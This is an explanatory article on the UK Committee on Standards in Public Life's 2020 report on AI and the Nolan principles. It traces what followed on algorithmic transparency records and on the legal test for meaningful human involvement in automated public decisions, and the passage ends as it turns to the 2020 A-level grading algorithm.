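# Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards (2020): how AI strains the Nolan principles

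## The 2020 report and its central argument

*Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards* (2020) is a report by the UK's Committee on Standards in Public Life on whether the ethical principles that govern British public servants still work when software is involved in their decisions. John Major, then Prime Minister, set up the Committee in October 1994 to examine the conduct of people who hold public office. It advised the Prime Minister, who appointed its members, and could not investigate individual allegations of misconduct. Its chair during the review was Lord Evans of Weardale, a former head of MI5, the domestic security service.

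The seven principles, named after Lord Nolan, the Committee's first chair, are selflessness, integrity, objectivity, accountability, openness, honesty and leadership. Three of them matter most for AI. Openness means acting and deciding transparently, and withholding information only for clear and lawful reasons. Accountability means answering to the public for decisions and submitting to the scrutiny this requires. Objectivity means deciding impartially, fairly and on merit, using the best evidence and without discrimination or bias.

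The principles apply to ministers, councillors, civil servants, police officers, teachers and NHS staff, and also to private firms that deliver public services. These firms matter here because public bodies are more likely to buy AI from a company than to build it. However, nobody regulates the principles, and breaching them carries no formal sanction, a point that the Committee's successor, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, repeats in *The Ethics & Integrity Commission, One Year On* (2026). Any enforcement has to come from the law, regulators or an organisation's own management.

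The Committee turned to AI in 2019, its twenty-fifth year, to look at the future of public services. In a statement that ITPro quoted in *Public sector to be probed over AI and data-driven tech use*, it said that data-driven tools could improve the pace and scale of services but raised "major ethical and practical challenges" for the Nolan principles. It also concentrated on the state because people cannot always opt out of a public service the way they can refuse a company's product.

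The Committee used "AI" mainly to mean machine learning, software that finds patterns in past data and applies them to new cases. The system derives its decision rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them, so it can pick up any faults in the examples. In 2017, for instance, researchers applied machine learning to public data on schools, looking for patterns that might reveal a failing one. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, then began to use machine learning to target its inspections. Teachers protested that the tool was unfair and opaque and could deepen existing biases.

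Most of the systems the Committee saw were still in development or at the proof-of-concept stage. Health and policing had gone furthest, with tools that identified eye disease or predicted reoffending. But the Committee may have missed systems that were already past the trial stage. It cited a *Guardian* report that a third of councils were using algorithms in welfare decisions, and it found government to be "failing on openness" partly because even specialists could not find out where AI was in use.

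### The evidence and the poll

The Committee and its staff held 50 meetings and calls with individual stakeholders and three roundtable seminars. They received written material from 20 individuals and organisations, but ran no formal public consultation. The polling company Deltapoll ran two focus groups for them, one with members of the public and one with front-line officials. The Committee did not audit any system itself, so the evidence was mostly testimony and opinion, much of it from people who knew the field well.

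Deltapoll also surveyed 2,016 adults in Great Britain between 14 and 17 June 2019. It described AI as software that analyses millions of data points, finds patterns and uses them to reach a conclusion. It then asked respondents how comfortable they would be with six uses of AI in government and the public sector.

| Use of AI | Comfortable (%) | Uncomfortable (%) | Net comfort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
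| Identifying fraud in immigration checks | 64 | 26 | +38 |
| Scanning CVs for unqualified applicants | 53 | 33 | +20 |
| Reading medical scans and diagnosing cancer | 53 | 36 | +17 |
| Predicting whether petty criminals will commit serious gun or knife crime | 40 | 47 | -7 |
| Devising a care plan for a seven-year-old with special educational needs | 34 | 51 | -17 |
| Evaluating whether to release a prisoner, by predicting reoffending | 22 | 67 | -45 |

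People were most uncomfortable with AI where the software would judge what a particular person was going to do, or what a particular child needed. Discomfort did not simply rise with the harm a mistake could cause. More people were comfortable than uncomfortable with AI reading scans, even though a missed cancer can kill.

Only 31% of respondents were confident that government and the public sector would use AI ethically, and 53% were not. When asked what would make them more comfortable, 69% chose a human operator with the final say, 66% chose a right of appeal to a human specialist, 54% chose an accuracy rate of 95%, and 51% chose an easy explanation of the decision. Approval by a government ethics regulator came last, at 36%, and 11% said it would make them *less* comfortable. This result is consistent with the Committee's eventual conclusion that the UK needed no AI regulator, but the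 Committee did not cite it in support. It would have been weak evidence anyway, because a regulator can prevent harm without reassuring people.

### The argument in steps

The Committee did not set out its reasoning as a numbered chain, but it comes to this:

1. The seven principles remain valid for AI and need no rewriting.
2. AI strains three of them (openness, accountability and objectivity), and it does so by routes that officials can identify.
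3. These strains are failures of governance, which good management and clear rules can correct.
4. Existing law, existing regulators and ordinary risk management can supply that correction, provided that a central expert body advises the regulators.
5. The UK therefore needs no new AI regulator.

For the first step, the Committee relied on a general consensus among its contributors and on how embedded the principles already are in public life. The ministerial codes of all four UK governments mention them, and they form the basis of the codes of conduct that local authorities must have. The principles describe how "holders of public office" should behave, and software holds no office, but the Committee's earlier work answers most of this objection. In 2013 it observed that many public bodies were moving from an emphasis on personal standards towards managing risks to standards across the whole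 organisation. On that view, an AI system is one more source of risk for which office-holders answer. But the first step then establishes fairly little. The principles still apply because they are general, and the Committee accepted that they cannot guide behaviour without codes, guidance and policy to spell them out, so the argument depends mostly on the later steps.

Openness suffers when public bodies do not publish where they use AI. Accountability suffers when AI makes it unclear who in an organisation answers for what, blurs responsibility for a key decision, or leaves an official unable to explain it. Objectivity suffers when flawed data leads a system to treat some groups unfairly, a problem known as data bias. The Committee considered data bias a serious concern but thought fears of unexplainable "black box" systems might be overstated.

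The Committee then argued that AI is "a new challenge that can be solved with existing tools". It said senior leaders should assess the risk that a system poses to public standards, reduce it to a level acceptable for the context, and answer for the result. The same technology can call for very different treatment depending on its use. A council might reasonably automate text messages reminding residents to pay their council tax, but the Committee thought it would be wrong to automate parole decisions.

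The fourth step is harder to accept because it is in tension with the Committee's own findings. In the blog post *High standards can help unleash the potential of AI* (2020), published the same day as the report, the Committee wrote that it did not call for a change in the law. It considered data protection law and the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race and sex, to be sound foundations. Yet the same post reported a "worrying ambiguity" about how the Equality Act applied to AI, and the report called the regulatory framework as a whole "not yet fit for purpose". These statements are consistent only if the fault lies mainly in how public bodies understand and apply the law rather than in the law itself, as the Committee believed. The Committee did accept that anti-discrimination law might need revising later if the Act turned out not to cover discrimination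 through hidden proxies, such as a postcode standing in for ethnicity.

The Committee's comparison of health and policing raises more doubt about its plan to rely on existing regulators. Doctors were confident about AI because medicine already had strict arrangements for trials, testing and reporting that could also cover new tools. Policing had no clear process for evaluating, buying or deploying such tools, which left the safeguards to individual forces. The Committee judged policing to be "far more representative of the wider public sector". If so, the plan was strongest in health, the less typical of the two sectors.

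The Committee made 15 recommendations. In eight, it asked government, national bodies and regulators for a single authoritative set of ethical principles, guidance on the Equality Act, ethical requirements in procurement, mandatory published impact assessments, and guidelines on disclosing AI systems. In the other seven, it asked providers of public services, including private firms, to assess risks at the design stage, allocate responsibility clearly, monitor their systems, submit to oversight, tell people how to appeal, and train their staff.

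### Whether an adviser could do a regulator's job

Lord Sales, a Justice of the UK Supreme Court, had argued the opposite in a 2019 lecture. By the Committee's account, he called for an independent expert commission on algorithms, with technical specialists, lawyers and ethicists on its staff. He argued that the issues were so large and impenetrable that the country needed such a body to guard against legal and ethical dangers, and that government lacked the technical capacity to do this well itself. Emma Carmel, a social policy academic at the University of Bath, suggested in evidence a statutory body that could license the technology, similar to the fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority.

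The Committee agreed that AI needed extra scrutiny and independent advice, but it rejected a single AI regulator for two reasons. The risks of an automated decision depend on the setting, so whoever reviews the decision must know the sector. A new regulator would also inevitably overlap with bodies that already had to deal with AI in their own fields. Helen Margetts, who directed public policy research at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, told the Committee that existing regulators had a lot of expertise that government should build on.

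This is a good reason to keep the sector regulators in charge of their sectors, but a weaker reason not to add a central regulator. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission already work across every sector, and the Committee relied heavily on them. It also conceded much of Lord Sales's point about capacity, since it thought existing regulators were unlikely to cope without guidance from a central body. The remaining dispute was whether the central experts should have powers of their own or only give advice.

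The Committee recommended a "regulatory assurance body" to identify gaps in regulation and advise both regulators and government. It endorsed the government's plan to give this role to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the government's new advisory body on data and AI. The Committee said the Centre would need full independence from government, and that to secure this, ministers should first settle its purpose and then establish it by Act of Parliament.

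That did not happen in the following years. In the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the Committee on Standards in Public Life's 2020 Report* (2021), the government said that it had consulted on whether statutory status would help the Centre, but made no promise. The job of identifying regulatory gaps went to a new forum of regulators and a larger working group. In July 2023 Lord Evans was still asking the minister for AI what the Centre's future functions would be. According to the Committee's 2024 follow-up, also titled *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, the Centre's primary role was now to develop tools and techniques for the responsible adoption of AI. In February 2024 the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. A new central function inside government would monitor risk and support coordination among regulators.

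The Committee generously described this approach as "aligned" with its recommendation. The government had kept the division of labour, with sector regulators leading and a central team supporting them, but had dropped the independence that the Committee had thought necessary.

The Committee wrote to 49 regulators in July 2023, and 25 replied. Almost all of those were reviewing or adapting their practices, while three had changed nothing. Some said that restricted finances limited how fast and how far they could go, and the Office of Rail and Road, one of the three, cited a lack of in-house skills. Most relied on codes of conduct and professional standards rather than regulating AI as such. Several expected to need more support. The Nursing and Midwifery Council wanted a "pooled team of AI experts", and the Office for Statistics Regulation said that a regulatory assurance body of the kind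 proposed in 2020 would help it. Nearly half of the regulators did not reply, and they may well have done less, so the true position was probably somewhat worse than the replies suggest.

The technology had also advanced. In its *Submission to Lords Communications and Digital Committee Inquiry on Large Language Models* (2023), the Committee said further work might lead it to add to or modify its recommendations. The 2024 follow-up summarised what government, regulators and public bodies had reported, but expressly did not assess the policy framework.

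The Ethics and Integrity Commission replaced the Committee on 13 October 2025, and Doug Chalmers, the Committee's final chair, became the Commission's first, according to the Institute for Government's *Ethics and Integrity Commission*. The government says the Commission advises public authorities on codes of conduct and is not a regulator. The two reviews it launched in its first year dealt with public ombudsmen and with lobbying and related interests, not AI. When it announced its *Annual Letter to the Prime Minister on the health of ethical standards* (2026), it singled out reforms in local government and lobbying.

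In September 2026 the campaign organisation Open Rights Group, supported by three MPs from different parties, called public-sector AI opaque and unaccountable in *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*. Eleven days later, the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which described the law on AI as "patchy and confused" and found that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI", so some people harmed by AI will get no redress. The committee's inquiry also covered private companies, so it is an imperfect test of a plan for the public sector. But the coordination it found missing is close to what the 2020 plan asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to provide. The committee called on the government to act immediately, and the government had two months to respond.

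## Openness: whether the public can find out where government uses AI

A person dealing with a public body may want to know whether it uses AI and for what purpose, which is a separate question from how a system reached its conclusion about that person. A benefits claimant can know that a department scores applications for fraud risk without knowing why her own score was high. But she is unlikely to ask for an explanation if she has never heard of the system. The Committee treated the existence and purpose of systems as a matter of openness, and dealt with explanations of individual decisions mainly under accountability.

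The Committee on Standards in Public Life set a fairly low bar for openness. Public bodies had to disclose what a system was for, how they were using it and how it affected citizens' lives. They did not have to publish every detail of every use, and the Committee thought that publishing source code might be neither necessary nor desirable. People in its focus groups clearly preferred openness, but they found too much information as unhelpful as too little. A page of plain English about each system would probably have met the Committee's minimum.

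### Why the Committee found government failing

Government published no central audit of its AI, and public bodies rarely volunteered information about their systems. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation told the Committee it was "not aware of any body with systematic knowledge" of where the public sector was using automated decision-making tools. Most of what outsiders knew came from journalists and academics, who pieced it together from freedom of information requests, parliamentary questions and badly formatted procurement data. Crofton Black, who investigated government data systems for the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, wrote that people were "baffled as to what exactly is going on and who is doing it".

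The problem was particularly pressing in policing and criminal justice, where many contributors had trouble getting important information about new technologies. Karen Yeung, a professor of law and computer science at the University of Birmingham, described a "serious lack of transparency" about the technologies police were already using. The Committee found this especially worrying because facial recognition and similar surveillance tools can undermine human rights.

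All this is testimony, but it is good evidence on whether the public could find out where government used AI. Staff at the Centre and at the Alan Turing Institute worked closely with government on AI policy, and if they could not find out which departments were using AI, an ordinary citizen had little chance. The testimony could not establish how much AI use had gone undisclosed.

Companies that sell AI systems to public bodies may cite commercial confidentiality to avoid disclosure. People working on public-sector AI projects told the Committee that negative and sensationalist press coverage also made public bodies wary of disclosure. Mark Kleinman, a professor of public policy at King's College London, argued that when information is lacking, negative stories can spread as easily as positive ones. If he is right, keeping quiet makes the coverage worse in the long run, but each public body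 still has a reason to wait for others to disclose first.

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 was of limited help in finding out where government used AI. It gives anyone the right to ask a public authority for information, and it requires each authority to publish some information without being asked, under a scheme approved by the Information Commissioner. In principle, this already covers AI. But the Information Commissioner's Office told the Committee that these schemes were not necessarily useful for enforcing transparency, because it is difficult to assess how far public bodies comply. The right to ask is also limited, because a requester normally has to suspect that a system exists.

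The right also does not extend to private providers of public services. Someone can ask a council about a system that a contractor runs for it, but cannot put the request to the contractor. In 2018 the Committee recommended that government consult on extending the Act to private providers, to cover information about how they perform government contracts. In 2020 it said that AI made this more urgent, but did not include it among the 15 recommendations. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport did not address it in the government's 2021 response.

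The Committee considered two projects transparent. The ethics committee of the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, which advises on data science projects that the force's analysts propose, published its minutes in full, including its criticisms of police practice. Moorfields Eye Hospital, which had worked with the AI company DeepMind since 2016, had a section on its website about the project, with questions and answers and the latest news. The Moorfields page was probably more useful to patients, while the West Midlands minutes were more useful to critics because they recorded what informed outsiders thought was wrong with a proposal.

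No regulation or institution required either body to do this. Policy experts told the Committee that the strongest push for openness often came from individual staff acting on conscience. Whether a service is open therefore depends largely on chance.

### Guidelines instead of a register

In his foreword, Lord Evans wrote that transparency and data bias urgently needed "practical guidance and enforceable regulation". Recommendation 2 would require every public body to publish a statement of how its AI complied with the law before using it to deliver services. Under recommendation 8, government would write guidelines on which features of a system call for disclosure, such as using personal data to make predictions, and on what information public bodies should publish and how. But neither recommendation included a penalty or gave anyone the job of checking compliance. The separate proposal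 for mandatory, published impact assessments came closest to an enforceable rule.

The mismatch matters because the Committee had just heard that an existing legal duty to publish was hard to police, and guidelines without legal force would presumably be harder still. The guidelines would at least set out what officials should disclose about AI, which legislation from 2000 does not. That would help public bodies that did not know what to publish, but the evidence suggested that many were instead worried about press coverage or their suppliers' secrets, and guidelines would do much less to change that.

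A stronger option was available. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, had recommended a register of algorithmic systems in criminal justice. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation thought that a register might suit other parts of the public sector too, and was interested in overseeing one. The Committee accepted that a register could extend beyond criminal justice if it had a sensible threshold for inclusion, but then advised against a centralised database on three grounds:

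- It would be an extensive and perhaps overwhelming bureaucratic task, even with a high threshold.
- It might be of little use to the public. Contributors had criticised similar registers of procurement data as poorly formatted, incomplete and difficult to search.
- People who wanted to know how a public body operated would go to that body's own website.

### What government built

The government then built something very close to a register. In its May 2021 response, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport said it would explore a mechanism for transparency about algorithms in decision-making, pilot it that year and consider what a wider rollout would need. It did not promise the legal statements that the Committee on Standards in Public Life had asked for, and it gave much the same answer on disclosure guidelines. This work led in November 2021 to the Algorithmic Transparency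 Recording Standard, a template on which a public body records how and why it uses an algorithmic tool. According to the Committee's 2024 account, the government presented the Standard as its answer on disclosure and said that it also covered legal requirements and impact assessments.

The Standard was voluntary until February 2024, when the government announced that all departments would have to use it. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), which followed in December, applies to departments and to their arm's-length bodies that serve the public or routinely deal with it. They must publish a record for any tool that either significantly influences a decision affecting the public or interacts directly with the public.

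Whether a tool needs a record depends much more on how it is used than on the technology behind it. Software that turns handwriting into text needs no record if a department uses it to digitise an archive, but probably does if the department uses it to read paper application forms, because poor performance on some people's handwriting could affect their chances. The policy doesn't cover a civil servant's use of a general-purpose assistant such as Microsoft Copilot to summarise internal meetings, but it does cover a tool that summarises the public's responses to a consultation. This threshold is sensible and more precise than the one the Committee offered, but it will be hard to apply when an official informally uses a general-purpose assistant on somebody's case.

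The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act. Officials are to imagine that someone has requested the full record, and to remove whatever they would lawfully withhold. If they would refuse even to confirm that the tool existed, they publish nothing, although the government expects this to be rare. The policy is firmer on suppliers. It warns that applying the commercial exemption too broadly would undermine the policy's whole purpose, and it tells public bodies to make clear what transparency they expect when they invite bids. In a November 2025 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), the technology minister Ian Murray said that suppliers had to provide enough information for the records, subject to exemptions for commercial sensitivity. This approach deals with confidentiality more directly than the 2020 recommendations on disclosure did.

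The Standard falls short of recommendation 2 on timing, because a tool may already be affecting people by the time its record is published. The Committee wanted a public statement before a system went into service. The policy requires a record for tools in a pilot or in full operation, and a UK government press release on one batch of records said publication would come once a tool was live or in a public pilot.

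### How the case against a register has held up

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the government maintained a register of its AI systems. Murray's reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), was to point to the central repository of records on GOV.UK. That repository has been a practical test of the Committee's three objections.

Publishing the records has not overwhelmed central government. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports more than 70 records by May 2025, and *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports 125 by April 2026. The numbers may be low partly because there was less to record than the Committee feared. The National Audit Office, parliament's spending watchdog, surveyed government bodies for a 2024 report and found that AI was not yet widely used across government. But progress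 has been slow. According to the OECD article, departments met a pledge to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March that year. The deadline came almost two years after the government announced the requirement, and the pledge left out the departments' associated public bodies. Covering every council, police force and NHS trust would be a much bigger job, so the Committee could still be right about the wider public sector.

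The problem of format has proved solvable. Every record follows one template, and readers can filter the repository by organisation, function, region and stage of development. The Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes the template as having two tiers, with a plain-language summary for the public and detailed information for experts.

The Committee was probably right that few people would think of looking in a central database, but this is a weak objection to having one. Officials tested public opinion on algorithmic transparency, according to the Open Government Partnership, an international alliance of governments and civil society groups. They found that people might not seek out the information themselves, but liked having it on the public record and wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise it for them. The Committee's most telling witnesses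 were specialists who could not find out where AI was in use, and a central list helps them far more than hundreds of separate websites would. Public bodies can still put the same information on their own sites.

The risk that a register would be incomplete is much harder to dismiss. Departments themselves identify which of their tools need a record, so when a record is absent, an outsider cannot easily tell whether the department failed to publish it or has no tool that needs one. In the June 2026 version of the UK government's *Algorithmic transparency records*, the menu for filtering by organisation lists 16 of the 17 bodies in the first phase of the mandatory rollout. The exception is the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which may have broken the rule or may have no tool that qualifies. The government's own counts have also differed. Murray's November 2025 answer put the total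 at "over 36" records, six months after the Government Digital Service had counted more than 70.

### What a reader learns from a record

The repository, titled *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, lists tools ranging from a mortgage repayment calculator to ones that assess the risk of reoffending among people supervised by the prison and probation service. One entry concerns Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age. Claimants can ask for an advance, a loan against their first payment, and the entry's one-line summary is "Risk assessment of Universal Credit Advances for fraud prevention". The table compares that summary, and the part of the template for further detail, with the Committee's minimum.

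| The Committee's minimum | What the summary line gives | Where the template asks for more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose of the system | Preventing fraud in advances | Plain-language summary |
| How officials use it | It assesses risk, with no indication of who acts on the result | Decision-making process and human oversight |
| How it affects citizens | Only that it concerns people who ask for an advance | Risk and impact assessments |

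So the line alone meets the first part of the minimum, some of the second and almost none of the third. A claimant would care most about the effect on citizens, including whether a high score delays or stops payment and how often the score is wrong. The template has room for these answers, but how much a reader learns depends on how specific officials choose to be. The policy lets them describe data or methods in broad terms if detail might help people game the tool, and fraud detection is the most obvious case. But officials can describe the data broadly and still explain clearly what happens to the claimant.

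Other summaries are more informative. One describes an AI service that suggests wording for sections of a children's home inspection report, based on the written evidence from the inspection. A reader can learn from that single sentence what the tool does, what material it uses and roughly at what stage it is used.

There is less evidence on the quality of the records than on their number, and much of it comes from people close to the Standard. Arriagada and Garrido (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, compared the British repository with ones in Chile and the EU, but they worked with colleagues from all three projects on the study. In *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), the Government Digital Service said it would assess over the following year whether existing records met its original aims. A later review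 with an international group of AI experts produced recommendations, which the government was still considering in spring 2026.

### Who is still outside

The requirement is government policy, not legislation. In an answer on Parallel Parliament, the government said it enforces the Standard through processes such as digital spending controls, which apply when a team requests a budget for a relevant tool. These controls are a stronger means of enforcement than the Committee's guidelines would have provided. They probably work better on new projects than on tools that are already running and need no new money. They also leave enforcement inside government, whereas the Committee's foreword had called for regulation.

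The bigger gap is in who must comply. The mandatory policy excludes organisations that are not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so private providers have no duty of their own to publish records. A department must record a supplier's tool that it uses itself, but it is less clear whether it must do so when a contractor uses the tool to run a service on its behalf. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages records from the public sector beyond central government. The government has said since 2024 that it intends to extend the requirement over time.

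Councils and police forces can therefore still choose whether to disclose their use of AI, as they could in 2020. The June 2026 menu lists nine councils out of several hundred in the UK, far fewer than the third that were reportedly using algorithms in welfare decisions in 2019. The menu may lag behind the records, but hardly by enough to explain the difference. It has only two entries for policing, where the Committee heard the strongest complaints about secrecy. One is a joint entry for Hampshire and Thames Valley, and the other is for West Midlands Police, whose ethics committee was already publishing its minutes when the Committee looked for good examples.

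## Accountability: who answers for an automated decision

The Committee on Standards in Public Life worried that AI could make decisions difficult to explain. It also worried that AI could obscure the chain of accountability inside an organisation and make it unclear who is responsible for a key decision. Both can happen even when everyone understands how the system works.

The Committee said it was too early to judge whether public bodies were failing on accountability, though it had found them failing on openness. This was reasonable because most of the systems it saw were still on trial, and an organisation mainly shows whether it will answer for a system after the system has gone wrong.

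### Why it falls to senior leaders

The Committee used "accountability" to mean who in an organisation answers for how it uses a system, and "responsibility" to mean how much a human takes part in each decision. A chief executive can therefore be accountable for thousands of decisions she took no part in.

The Committee argued that a failure in an AI system usually has several causes, because the outcome depends on the data, the software and the people who act on the output. No designer, builder or operator controls every cause. Each official answers professionally for their own part, but senior leaders chose to adopt the system, and they decide how to train staff, how to check the data and whether officials can override the software. The Committee therefore concluded that these leaders should answer for the system's decisions.

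Suppose a benefits department buys a tool that compares claimants' declared earnings with payroll records and recommends stopping payments that look fraudulent. One man's employer pays December wages early, so two pay packets fall in the same month. The tool treats the second as undeclared income and recommends stopping his benefit. An official with 200 recommendations to clear that day accepts it, and the claimant cannot pay his rent. The table compares what each person did with the division of duties the Committee suggested.

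| Role | Suggested duties | In the invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official operating the system | Check input data, identify false positives and errors, accept or reject recommendations | Accepted the recommendation without looking at the payslips |
| Project manager | Oversee the whole process, assess the effect on groups of people, monitor and improve the system | Never tested the tool on people with irregular pay dates |
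| Senior leader | Decide to introduce the system, set its governance, assess its effect on the policy area | Approved a workload that left about two minutes for each case |

Disciplining the official would achieve little, since her replacement would have the same two minutes. The Committee thought it unreasonable to hold operators accountable for accepting or rejecting a recommendation if nobody had trained them properly, and it is just as unreasonable if they have no time. Of the three people, only the senior leader could have changed the workload. In recommendation 11, the Committee also asked organisations to document who is responsible for what, which would make a failure like this one easier to trace.

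Leaders may have to answer for systems they cannot judge. The Committee complained that the government's main guide to AI ethics ran to nearly 100 pages and assumed more technical knowledge than the leaders of a council, school or police force could reasonably have. It wanted simpler guidance and continuous training. It also said public bodies should be prepared to abandon a project even after spending a lot of money on it, which leaves leaders free to refuse to deploy a tool when they cannot tell whether it is safe.

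Leaders also need someone to answer to. Campaign groups such as Liberty and Big Brother Watch had scrutinised police technology, but some contributors doubted that such groups could keep up once AI had spread across government. For high-risk areas, the Committee favoured independent ethics committees and said that public bodies should act on their recommendations. But in recommendation 13 it left this out and asked only for oversight mechanisms that allow proper scrutiny, so a leader could follow the recommendation fully and still ignore an ethics committee's advice.

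### How much the human has to do

The Committee placed the arrangements on a spectrum from limited to full human responsibility. At the limited end, the system makes each decision, and officials only monitor and evaluate its overall performance to find problems. The next arrangement is the "human in the loop", where the system works largely on its own but an official can see how it weighs different factors and intervene. In a human-AI partnership, the two produce the outcome together. At the full-responsibility end, the system is only a decision-support tool. For example, software that identifies a malignant melanoma makes a recommendation to a doctor, who keeps the final say on diagnosis and treatment.

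Some contributors disliked the idea of a human in the loop. They argued that it treats the machine as fixed and fits human judgement around it, instead of designing the service around people. They preferred a partnership, with an element of human control at every stage from design through procurement to use. This is good advice for designing a service but less helpful for deciding who answers for a particular result, because if an official and a system contribute equally to a decision, the official can more easily say that it was not really hers. Responsibility is clearer with decision support, provided that the official really does decide.

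In line with its poll, the Committee wanted officials to stay involved in every automated decision process, but left senior leaders to decide how much. Some contributors had warned that making officials intervene in every simple decision would be neither fair nor plausible.

Jacob Turner, a barrister who had written a book on regulating AI, told the Committee that the more independently AI takes decisions, the harder it will be to attribute them to human beings. That could leave nobody legally liable. One solution would be to give AI legal personhood, so that it could be liable for its own decisions as a company is. This would need radical changes to the law, and most of the experts rejected it because they thought high ethical standards require some human responsibility. The Committee added that officials have more incentive to check a system if they must answer to the public for what it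 does.

Making AI a legal person would weaken that incentive, and public services need this change less than Turner's warning might suggest. He was worried about liability, for instance in negligence. The man in the invented case mainly wants his benefit back, and he can appeal against the department's decision without proving that any particular person was careless.

### Whether a token check escapes the law

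Light human involvement is easy to add to a decision, so it matters whether the law sets a minimum for it. In 2020 the main rule was Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law of which the UK kept its own version after Brexit. It gave people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that had legal or similarly significant effects. Fieldfisher's *Article 22 GDPR* reproduces the text, which made exceptions for decisions that were necessary for a contract, authorised by domestic law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

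Legal experts told the Committee that the word "solely" undermined the rule. If a department had an official glance at each result and approve it, the decision would no longer be solely automated, even if the official had no power to change it. Data protection experts suggested extending the rule to decisions based "solely or predominantly" on automation, or defining what kind of human involvement counts.

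The Committee thought the existing law was adequate. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had already said in guidance that automatically approving a system's output was not enough, and a European group of data protection regulators agreed. The Committee also believed that courts had to consider the ICO's guidance, but this looks too confident. *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) distinguishes ordinary guidance, which is not binding, from a statutory code, which courts must take into account in relevant cases. A judge might well have found the guidance persuasive, but the safeguard depended on a regulator's interpretation of a word that Parliament could have clarified.

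Parliament has since clarified it through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 with four new articles. These came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their behaviour, health or finances. The new test is a version of the experts' second suggested change and addresses their objection about the cursory glance.

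But the Act also relaxed the rule. An organisation with a lawful basis for using the data can now generally make significant decisions solely by automated means if it puts safeguards in place. The main remaining restriction covers decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, and it has exceptions. The legal charity Public Law Project told Parliament in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that the change would remove an existing right for all decisions that don't use such data. The practical loss is probably smaller in public services than in private companies, because Article 22 already let public bodies automate decisions that domestic law authorised. But public bodies without that authority, which used to be prohibited from automating these decisions, can now do so if they meet the conditions.

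Ministers can also adjust the test by making regulations, with Parliament's approval, that declare whether human involvement in certain kinds of case is meaningful. They could use this power to stop the rubber-stamping of benefits decisions, or to approve a minimal human check. Parliament set a lower standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions are not "entirely automated" if a human merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. This is close to the loophole that lawyers had described to the Committee.

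For everyone else under the GDPR, the ICO published a draft of its views on 31 March 2026. In the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) ("ADM" stands for automated decision-making), it says that for human involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- review the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
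- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The person should do this for every decision, before the organisation applies it. Occasional spot checks are not enough, and neither is designing the system or entering the data. By this standard, the official with two minutes per case is probably not meaningfully involved, because she did not look at the evidence behind the recommendation, even though she could have rejected it. Decisions would also count as solely automated if officials only monitored the system's overall performance, and might if a human stepped in only now and then.

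Fiona Butcher, of the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, told the Committee that when a machine has to decide very quickly, a human is still accountable for having designed and tested it. This is compatible with the ICO's test, which concerns only involvement, because a person can be accountable for a system without having been involved in the particular decision. Someone affected by a fully automated decision should therefore have both a leader who answers for the system and the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

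The standard is not yet settled. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) was still draft guidance in August 2026, according to Arnold & Porter. The ICO says it will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

Early evidence on practice is discouraging, though it comes from recruitment. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding, quoted in Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, was that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* adds that many had described their tools as decision support, though often no human was meaningfully involved. A sample of 30 employers cannot show how common the problem is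 in government, but a public body could easily make the same mistake. The department in the invented case would surely have called its tool decision support. More generally, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

Even a well-trained official with plenty of time may trust the software too much. The ICO's criteria mostly concern whether she is in a position to correct the system, so she may meet them all and still miss its errors. If staff accept 99% of recommendations, the tool may be very accurate or the staff may be inattentive. A department could find out which by adding cases with known errors to the queue and counting how many its staff catch.

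### The A-level grades of 2020

Six months after the Committee reported, a government algorithm went wrong publicly. The pandemic had closed schools, and hundreds of thousands of pupils could not sit their exams. A-levels largely determine who gets into university in England. The Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, told the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the national spread of grades similar to earlier years.

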